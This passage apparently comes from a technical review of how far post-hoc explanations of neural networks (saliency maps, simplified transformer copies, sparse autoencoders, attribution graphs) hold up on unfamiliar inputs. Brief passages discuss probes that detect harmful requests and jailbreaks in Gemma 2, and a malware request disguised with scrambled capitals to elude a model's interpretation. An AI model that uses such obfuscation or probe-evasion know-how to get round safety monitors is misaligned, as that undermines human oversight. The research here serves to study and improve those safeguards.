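| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
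| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02, so the share of top-rated pixels inside the boxes fell from roughly 10% to 4%. The overlap also fell for gradient and occlusion maps. GradMask improved the overlap, but its networks did no better than guessing. On the heart task, masked training gave the highest AUROC, but its average map highlighted the patient's shoulders even more than the map for ordinary training did.

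Across the six rows, the correlation between AUROC and overlap is about 0.5 for hearts and −0.1 for pneumonia. Six averages are too few to establish much, but Viviano and colleagues also found no positive relationship across the individual training runs on real X-rays. They saw an obvious difference between the average maps for correct and incorrect predictions on the crosses, but not on the X-rays.

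The pneumonia overlaps are so low that small differences between them may mean little. If the boxes cover a tenth of an image, a map of random noise will have an overlap of about 0.05.

One comparison in the same data is more favourable to saliency maps. For networks with ordinary training, the planted correlation reduced AUROC and also reduced the overlap, from 0.42 to 0.33 for hearts and from 0.10 to 0.05 for pneumonia. The average maps moved towards the shoulders and, for pneumonia, the abdomen. Someone with maps from both a sound network and a faulty one might well have noticed the difference. But a developer usually has only one of the two, and the other rows show that a network can improve greatly while its map stays the same or gets worse.

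### What may explain the gains

The ActDiff penalty may not have caused the improvement on pneumonia. When Viviano and colleagues searched a wider range of settings, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about $10^{-12}$, which should have almost no effect, gave an AUROC of 0.71. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was hundreds of times lower than for ordinary training, and this may explain more of the gain. The finding about maps holds whatever the cause, because the networks that generalised much better still had lower overlap.

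The improvement on pneumonia also required advance information about the shift. Viviano and colleagues chose the settings using validation images in which the correlation was reversed. When the validation images had the same correlation as the training images and $\lambda$ was 1, ActDiff had a test AUROC of 0.33, slightly worse than the 0.37 for ordinary training. Ordinary training scored 0.92 on those validation images, so a developer checking them would not have seen the problem. For hearts, masked training and GradMask still helped under these conditions.

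Viviano and colleagues point out that a shortcut may lie inside the mask. The view of an X-ray, for example, affects the appearance of the whole chest. A network might also learn a filter from the lungs that happens to respond to something elsewhere. In either case, the location of the highlighted pixels does not show whether the network uses the right features. They also note that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test data were very large, and that other settings need testing before anyone draws strong conclusions.

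### Whether a map can reveal a wrong prediction

A saliency map might still be useful at a new hospital if it warned doctors that a particular prediction was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with X-rays from real hospitals and no planted correlation. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the NIH collection. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They tested both networks on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

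The networks scored each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pair of an X-ray and a finding. A network "flags" a finding if the finding's score exceeds a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and hospital, so there were many errors for a map to reveal.

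Chapagai and colleagues summarised each map by its anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image inside the chest}}.$$

If the chest fills 55% of an image and contains 88% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A map that spreads its attribution evenly has $E = 1$. The division matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues set out three hypotheses:

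1. For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct ones.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's own confidence makes it easier to detect errors at new hospitals.

They also checked whether the maps pointed to the right place within the chest. For 520 findings at Stanford, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the region that radiologists had outlined in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, their mark fell inside the region in 88.8% of cases. Results varied greatly between findings. At the NIH, DenseNet's peak was on the heart in 96.4% of cases of enlarged heart, though the heart's size makes it easy to hit. In Hanoi, its peak was in the right place in only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, a change in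 the thin lining around the lungs.

Grad-CAM worked poorly on the transformer, and its enrichment scores correlated little with those from LIME and SHAP. Chapagai and colleagues therefore relied mainly on LIME and SHAP to interpret that network. Both networks passed the randomisation test, so their Grad-CAM maps depended on what the networks had learned.

#### Changes in the maps between hospitals

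DenseNet's median enrichment over all flags was almost the same at every hospital, but this stability was misleading because the mix of findings differed. The maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and they were not more concentrated by a statistically significant amount for any finding. For the transformer, the changes went in both directions.

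A monitoring system could use such changes to detect that the X-rays come from a different source, but not that the network has become less accurate. DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, even though some of the maps were less concentrated on the chest. Part of the rise may reflect better labels, because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

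#### Enrichment against confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the margin, the distance between a network's output and the threshold on a log-odds scale. If the network gives a finding a probability of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.3, the margin is

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.25.$$

The table gives the AUROC for telling correct flags from wrong ones. The last column shows how much this AUROC changed when Chapagai and colleagues added enrichment to a detector that already used the margin and how well the network's outputs agreed for an X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients and evaluated it on the other half and at the new hospitals.

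| Network and hospital | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

At the NIH, enrichment was nearly useless even though the network had trained on X-rays from the same hospital. The margin was better in every row, though still far from reliable. According to the abstract, adding enrichment never improved the detector by more than 0.011. That figure comes from the upper ends of the confidence intervals, and the largest improvement measured for flags was 0.005.

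The difference would be noticeable in practice. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping them all.

The maps contained more information about missed findings. When DenseNet missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when there was nothing to find, the opposite of what one might expect. This makes sense if the network had detected real evidence but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captures such near misses, and adding enrichment to the detector fitted at the NIH changed its AUROC by at most 0.008. Refitting the detector with labels from each new hospital gave larger gains for missed findings, up to 0.052 for the transformer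 at Stanford.

### Why the detector got worse in Hanoi

At the NIH, DenseNet's flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, after accounting for the margin and mirror-image agreement. The fitted detector therefore gave enrichment a small negative weight, −0.071. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, so the same weight made the detector worse. The change was not limited to Grad-CAM, since LIME and SHAP enrichment for DenseNet also went from no better than chance at the NIH to above chance in Hanoi.

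Much of this reversal probably came from the mixture of findings. Suppose that flags for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.9 and flags for lung infiltration always have 1.4. If 80% of the heart flags and 20% of the infiltration flags are correct at one hospital, and the network makes equally many of each, enrichment separates correct flags from wrong ones with an AUROC of

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80.$$

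If the proportions are reversed at another hospital, the AUROC is 0.20. A map does not help to tell a correct heart flag from a wrong one at either hospital.

The real data fit this explanation. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Differences in label quality and X-ray view may also have contributed. All the Hanoi images show the back-to-front view, but almost two in five NIH test images do not.

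Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi changed the weight on enrichment to +0.348, but the improvement for flags was 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024. A hospital that already has labels would therefore gain little by using them to recalibrate a warning based on these maps.

### A map that rearranges the score

For DenseNet, the map and the prediction are connected by a simple identity. The network averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ over the $Z$ positions, multiplies the average by a learned weight $w_{kc}$ for class $c$, and adds the results and a constant $b_c$ to get the class score:

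$$f_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Changing the order of the sums gives

$$f_c - b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_k w_{kc} A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M$ is the class activation map. Its average is the class score minus a constant, so the map divides the score among places in the image.

Grad-CAM gives nearly the same map. The derivative of $f_c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_{kc}/Z$ at every position, so its average over positions is the same. Adding the weighted feature maps and setting negative values to zero gives $\max(0, M_{ij})/Z$. DenseNet's grid has 10 by 10 positions, so a heatmap that looks smooth on the X-ray is made from only 100 numbers.

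For example, take a grid of four positions with $b_c = 0$. The maps

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

both give a score of 1. If the top left position is in the lung and the bottom right one is outside the body, a doctor would trust the map on the left more, although the network is equally confident in both cases. The total amount of attribution therefore adds nothing to the score, but its location could.

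Enrichment measures location, and among flags it had almost no correlation with the margin, so the identity does not explain why enrichment failed to detect errors. A more direct reason, according to Chapagai and colleagues, is that a confident false alarm also needs strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest. For example, a harmless shadow in the lung could lead to a wrong flag for pneumonia with a plausible map. The identity does not apply to the transformer, which has no such averaging layer, but enrichment was no more useful there.

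Enrichment is a coarse summary because it gives the same score to attribution anywhere in the chest. A radiologist might notice that a map for an enlarged heart highlights the top of a lung, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether doctors can use maps this way. They also did not test other signals, such as disagreement between explanation methods. Their results concern individual predictions, and a map that cannot identify a wrong flag might still help a developer find a shortcut that affects many images, such as a hospital tag.

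### Training on explanations from several places

Some researchers report that training a network to have better explanations improves its performance on new data. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) used Terra Incognita, a set of about 11,000 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. They trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, repeating this so that each location was the test set once. Average accuracy was 53.0% with their method and 46.1% with ordinary training.

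The method needs no masks. It takes two images $x$ and $x'$ of the same kind of animal from different locations and blends them:

$$\tilde{x} = \tau x + (1 - \tau)x', \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The training loss penalises the difference between the explanation of the blended image, $g(\tilde{x})$, and the weighted average of the two original images' explanations, $\tau g(x) + (1-\tau)g(x')$. A second penalty, on the size of the explanations, discourages maps that spread attribution over the whole image.

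A network can be consistent in this way without using the animal in the image. If the explanation is the gradient, a linear model satisfies the condition perfectly even when all its weight is on the background, because its gradient is the same for every image. The method may still help, because a background feature from one location will often be missing from the other image in the pair.

The 46.1% for ordinary training came from an earlier study, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. In that study, blending images without using explanations reached 47.9%. On VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, the improvement was smaller, from 77.5% to 79.5%.

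Li and colleagues also removed each part of their method in turn, using one VLCS collection as the test set. Their explanation consistency metric measures the mismatch between the two explanations, so lower values are better.

| Training | Accuracy | Explanation mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 1.00 |
| Consistency penalty only | 78.1% | 0.91 |
| Size penalty only | 71.2% | 0.36 |
| Both penalties | 80.2% | 0.77 |

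The networks with by far the most consistent explanations had the lowest accuracy. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the consistency penalty, which changed the mismatch only slightly when used alone. These results support using explanations in training, but they do not show that comparing explanations can identify the network that generalises best.

An independent test of Li and colleagues' method was less encouraging. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one VLCS collection at a time and tested them on the other three. The method did better than ordinary training in 7 of the 12 combinations and worse in 5, and its average accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training. However, Hong and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and training on a single collection rules out blending images from different sources,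 which is the central idea of Li and colleagues' method.

The rival method trains a second network to find the part of each image that the classifier needs, then trains the classifier's Grad-CAM map to match it. It averaged 65.9% over the same 12 combinations and did better than ordinary training in 8. Mask quality affected accuracy. When Hong and colleagues used masks from a general-purpose segmentation program instead, accuracy on images from the training collection was lower than without any masks for all four collections.

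A penalty on explanations changes what a network learns, and this may improve generalisation even if a doctor cannot tell from the resulting maps whether it has. Viviano and colleagues found this with masked training on X-rays, which improved AUROC on both tasks while the average maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the body even more.

### Other ways to anticipate failure

Another approach is to analyse a network's internal activations as a whole, without attributing them to parts of the image. Each image gives one point in activation space, and the points for one class form a cloud. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of these clouds predicts how well a network's features will work for new classes.

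A standard measure of shape is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a cloud extends in. If $v_i$ is the variance along its $i$-th main direction,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

Variances of (1, 1, 1) give 3, while (1, 0.1, 0.1) gives about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. Chou and colleagues mainly used two related measures that give more weight to the points that matter for separating classes. One is an effective dimension, and the other, utility, is low when the network has compressed a class more than is useful.

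Chou and colleagues trained many networks on CIFAR-10, then tested how well a new linear classifier could use each network's features to recognise the classes in another dataset. Networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ greatly on the new classes, and higher dimension and utility generally went with better results. The researchers suggest that strong compression means a network depends on a small set of specialised features, as it might when it uses a shortcut.

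They then applied the measures to public networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights, where the newer set is more accurate on ImageNet. Across 14 such pairs and nine new datasets, the measures correctly predicted which set would do better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%. The comparisons are not independent, since eight of the 14 pairs belong to one family of networks. For the three vision transformers, the measures were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

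A new hospital is a different kind of shift, because the classes stay the same and only the images change. The closest test by Chou and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images with added noise, altered brightness and similar distortions. Accuracy on undistorted images was the best predictor, though not fully reliable, and the relationship with geometry did not carry over. The test therefore gives no reason to assume that geometric measures would predict failure at a new hospital.

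Removing information from the images can reveal more about why a network generalises badly. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that detect prostate tumours in ordinary stained tissue with networks that use infrared images of the same tissue. The infrared networks were less accurate on new patients (76.4% against 83.9%), although infrared images contain more chemical information.

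To find out why, Oh and colleagues reduced each image to its average colour or infrared spectrum and retrained the networks. Accuracy on new patients fell by more than 20 percentage points for stained tissue but by less than half a point for infrared. The infrared networks had evidently learned almost nothing from the tissue's shape that helped with new patients. A heatmap would be a poor way to discover this because it shows only locations.

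A modest number of local labels is enough to find some failures at a new hospital, without an explanation or a geometric measure. At the NIH, DenseNet flagged 42.4% of patients with edema, or fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it flagged 0.8%, and the transformer flagged none. DenseNet's scores still separated Stanford patients with edema from those without it fairly well (AUROC 0.83), so the main fault was the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds on a labelled local sample before use, then monitoring predictions with the margin instead of the maps.

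## Simplified copies of transformers on new kinds of input

Some post-hoc explanations simplify part of a network and describe the simplified version. For example, a researcher might reduce each 64-number activation vector in a language model to the two numbers that vary most, plot them, and notice that one tracks how deeply a phrase is nested in its sentence. The plot describes a copy of the network that uses only those two numbers from each vector. It explains the original network only where the copy behaves the same way, and people usually check this on text that resembles the training data.

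In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) built simplified copies of transformers and compared them with the original networks on unfamiliar inputs.

### One bracket string

Their main experiments used Dyck languages, which consist of strings of balanced brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. Suppose that a model has trained on strings with three types of bracket, nested at most two deep, such as `{[]()}`. It could then face three kinds of test:

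- `({}[])` has the same structure as the training string but different brackets.
- `{[]}({})` has a new structure but is no deeper.
- `(){[()]}` is three deep.

All three follow the rule that produced the training data. Tests like these measure systematic generalisation, because a model that learned the rule will complete them correctly, while one that memorised patterns may not.

The depth at each position in a string of brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets.

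| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `{` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The depth is now 1, so the model can look back for the most recent opening bracket at depth 1. That is the `{` in position 3, and the correct prediction is `}`.

A simplified copy that records only whether the depth is odd or even looks for the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth. This is the `(` in position 5, so the copy wrongly predicts `)`. On strings at most two deep, the copy never makes a mistake, because opening brackets there have only one odd depth and one even depth. No comparison on strings like the training data could therefore reveal the difference between the copy and the original.

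### Copies of a bracket model

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The models seemed to learn something close to the rule in the example, with the first layer calculating the depth and the second using it to find the matching bracket. The researchers scored the models only on closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they matched.

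The second layer finds the bracket by attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer. The current position has a vector called a query, and it and every earlier position have a vector called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position receives. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- For dimensionality reduction, they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, found the few directions that captured most of the variation, and discarded the rest of each 32-number vector.
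- For clustering, they sorted the same vectors into groups and replaced each key or query with the centre of the nearest group.
- For one-hot attention, they gave all the weight to the best-matching key. This change does not depend on any data.

| Test strings | Original model | Copy with fewer dimensions | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structure | Perfect accuracy | Same prediction nearly 100% of the time with four dimensions | Close match |
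| New structure | Almost perfect accuracy | Considerable deviation | Close match |
| Greater depth | About 75% accuracy | Less accurate than the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

Clustering produced the same kind of gap as dimensionality reduction. Even with eight dimensions, the copy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. When the original chose the wrong bracket at a shallower depth, it tended to be off by two levels, and so did the copy. Beyond depth 10, their errors differed. The copy could therefore help explain some of the original's mistakes at familiar depths but not at new ones.

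The one-hot copy erred in the other direction. On deep strings, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most weight of any single bracket but spread too much over the others. For example, if the correct key has a matching score of 3 and ten others have a score of 1, the correct one receives

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 10e} \approx 0.42$$

of the weight, and the others together can outvote it. One-hot attention gives it everything. Someone who studied this copy would conclude that the model handles deep nesting better than it does.

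Part of the gap on new structures may be due to length more than novelty. The strings with familiar structures had at most 30 brackets, while many of those with new structures were much longer. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings from the training distribution and got almost the same results as on long strings with new structures. Nearly all the fresh strings had new structures too, since even 16 pairs of brackets can form about 35 million structures if depth is unlimited. The copies were therefore already less faithful on ordinary long strings. The depth test is better evidence about distribution shift, because no training string was nested more than ten deep.

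### Code completion

The second set of experiments used larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each. A head is a separate attention mechanism with its own keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues trained the models to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on Java functions with deeper nesting and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

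They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and measured how often the copy agreed with the original on cases the original got right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages (p ≤ 0.005). Deeper Java functions showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code often makes the next bracket easy to predict.

The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. A copy of one attention head that kept 16 of its 64 dimensions agreed with the original on 75% of the characters in these words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The gaps were smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which can often be predicted from nearby characters.

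A third task was to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Copies matched the original equally well when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, but slightly less well when the commands were longer than in training.

One likely reason for the gaps is that dimensionality reduction keeps whatever varies most in the sample. If no training string is more than ten levels deep, a direction that distinguishes depth 11 from depth 13 may hardly vary in that sample, so the copy loses it. Including deeper strings in the sample might help, but a developer would have to know in advance which new inputs the model will receive. Even then, a feature that matters for generalisation may vary too little for the copy to retain it.

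Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only one component at a time, so their results don't show how large the gaps would be for a modern language model. They do show that a faithfulness score applies only to the inputs used to calculate it. Nearly 100% agreement on familiar bracket strings did not indicate how far the copy would depart from the model on other strings, or whether it would do better or worse than the model.

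### Sparse autoencoders on new inputs

Sparse autoencoders are also simplified copies, since they approximate each activation vector by a few directions from a large dictionary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much useful information the approximation preserves. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2. The unfamiliar test set came from different datasets, with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

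An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar requests and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes limited to about 20 autoencoder latents worked on familiar requests but were distinctly worse on new ones, and a probe limited to a single latent could not fit even the training data. Smith and colleagues had expected probes limited to a few latents to generalise better than the ordinary probe, because they would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

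They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction. Using the reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered the probes' performance by 0.0018 on familiar test requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The second loss is still modest, but about 27 times the first. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the loss on unfamiliar requests only to 0.039.

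Sam Marks replied that sparse probing does not test whether an autoencoder has decomposed the activations completely, because even with a perfect decomposition, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. This is a fair objection to the comparison with sparse probes, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The objection is weaker against the reconstruction test, where the probe could use everything the autoencoder had preserved.

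Results from other tasks vary. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. An earlier version of the paper reports an accuracy of about 0.8 for the best latents on familiar questions, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. On other datasets, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the linear probes. Good latents sometimes existed, but it is difficult for a user to identify them without labels from the new setting.

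*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared autoencoder probes with standard methods on many datasets. The autoencoder probes did better on some, but adding them to the methods a researcher could choose from did not consistently improve results. Adding them made results slightly worse when there was plenty of balanced data. The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

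Evidence from image models is more favourable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on autoencoder features were more accurate on out-of-distribution images than classifiers built on the original features. The paper suggests that training the autoencoder on ImageNet first may have made the classes easier to learn. If so, the autoencoder features were useful partly because they differed from the original ones, and that difference would not make them a more faithful description of the network.

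Part of the problem may be how autoencoders calculate their latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a toy test in which the training data contain concept A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing combination even when training gave them the correct latents. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of a few directions separately for each input, succeeded. Linear probes are not a general remedy, because they can also fail on new combinations when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

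Autoencoders can still help with generalisation by revealing shortcuts in the data. When Smith and colleagues inspected the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one that responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other shortcuts before the main comparison, which probably also helped the linear probes generalise. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, simpler methods can find such shortcuts too.

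### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph goes further and traces how features influence one another on the way to an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version developed at the AI company Anthropic. Between its attention steps, a transformer has blocks called MLPs, which process each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLPs with features that are mostly inactive. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

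$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where the matrices $W$ contain learned weights. Putting the imitations in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model.

The best replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

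Ameisen and colleagues build the graphs from a copy that they correct for each prompt. They add the reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention weights fixed, so the copy's output matches the original's exactly. Suppose the original computes $x^2$ and the copy computes $2x$. At $x = 3$ the copy is 3 too low, and adding 3 makes it exact. At $x = 4$ the corrected copy outputs 11, but the original outputs 16. A perfect match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the copy matches the original on other prompts, or that the two reach the output in the same way.

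The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no explanation of their own. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on them. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input without passing through an error node. If every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources and there are three steps between input and output, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is only $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

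To test whether the copy works the same way as the original, Ameisen and colleagues changed internal activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. The graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, and Ameisen and colleagues mainly use them that way. The developers say they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

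They also write that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function and fail on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a request for malware was disguised with erratic capitals and scrambled words. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised text were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had prompted the refusal. This is a problem for safety researchers, who are often interested in unusual prompts.

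Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also does not explain why the model attended to particular words. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking option B as correct, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Similarly, for induction, the graph shows which word the model copied but not why the model attended to it.

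Newer tools report a wide range of scores:

| Source | Model or prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CLT-Forge* (2026) | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Replacement about 0.8, completeness about 0.95 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) | Average over 100 prompts | Replacement 0.617, completeness 0.902 |
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) | A model with 0.6 billion weights, 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task | Same next token 98.7% of the time |

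These numbers cannot be ranked because the models and prompts differ. The 98.7% cannot be compared with the 50% for the 18-layer model, whose test excluded easy tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses its high agreement to argue that a poor copy does not explain why one kind of circuit was missing from the smallest model. High agreement is not enough to show this, because two models can choose the same token by different mechanisms. Under the better standard in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the whole replacement should behave like the original, and changing either one should have the same effect.

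### Models trained to be explained

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace all these problems to training. Standard training rewards a network only for its predictions, so nothing ties the variables of a later explanation, such as a probe's direction or an autoencoder's latent, to the calculation that produces the output. A probe can find information the network never uses, and an autoencoder can reconstruct activations without finding the units the network computes with. Methods that remove words may give the network inputs unlike any it was trained on.

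They therefore require an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it. The error $|\Delta - \hat\Delta|$ must stay below a stated tolerance, where $\Delta$ is the actual change in the output and $\hat\Delta$ is the change the explanation implies. Training must also have prepared the network for the intervention, for example by hiding words at random so that the network has already seen inputs with missing words.

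Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of labelled concepts just before its output. The score for each possible next token is a sum,

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts do not explain. If "sports" contributes 2, "politics" contributes 0.5 and the remainder is 1.5, the score is 4, and removing "sports" lowers it to exactly 2. Extra terms in the training loss keep the concepts close to their labels and discourage a large remainder.

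Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer reduced performance slightly, that this reduction did not grow with scale, and that larger models did better on their measures of interpretability. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The controlled comparison is better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, because Steerling-8B was trained with less computation than the models it was compared with.

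The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's weights. Preparing the data was a larger task, because training required labelling more than a trillion tokens with concepts from a library of over 33,000. Software built on language models created the library and the labels, and another language model did most of the quality checks, with people rating smaller samples. The method also cannot explain a model already trained in the ordinary way.

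The team has an interest in the conclusion because it belongs to Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, and a general distrust of post-hoc methods makes its alternative more attractive. The team also chose the measures on which its model improves with scale. Independent tests would be valuable, although much of the team's case against post-hoc methods relies on other people's experiments. One team member, Julius Adebayo, led the work on randomised networks and planted shortcuts years earlier.

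The argument shows that standard training does not guarantee that post-hoc explanations are correct. It does not show that every such explanation is wrong, and Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle. Researchers can also confirm a particular explanation after training by intervening, as they did when they pasted the copyright tag onto an image of a sports car.

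Their own guarantee is also limited, because the sum explains how concepts affect the next token but not how the many earlier layers turned the text into those concepts. They acknowledge that a variable labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. Using the same list of concepts in every training run makes explanations easier to compare, but two runs could still give a concept different weights, as the thermometer models did with their inputs.

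When the explanation is built into the model, the sum is part of the model's own calculation, so it remains exact on every input, whereas a separate copy can diverge from the original. The labels can still become inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs, because the model learned them from annotated training text. If the "sports" variable starts responding to military language in a new kind of document, the sum will still be correct, but a reader will misunderstand why the model chose the word.

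## What can be proved or tested about an explanation

Researchers can prove some claims about an explanation of an existing model, or test them by running the model many times. These guarantees apply only to precisely stated claims, which often differ from what the user wants to know.

### Certificates that the prediction will not change

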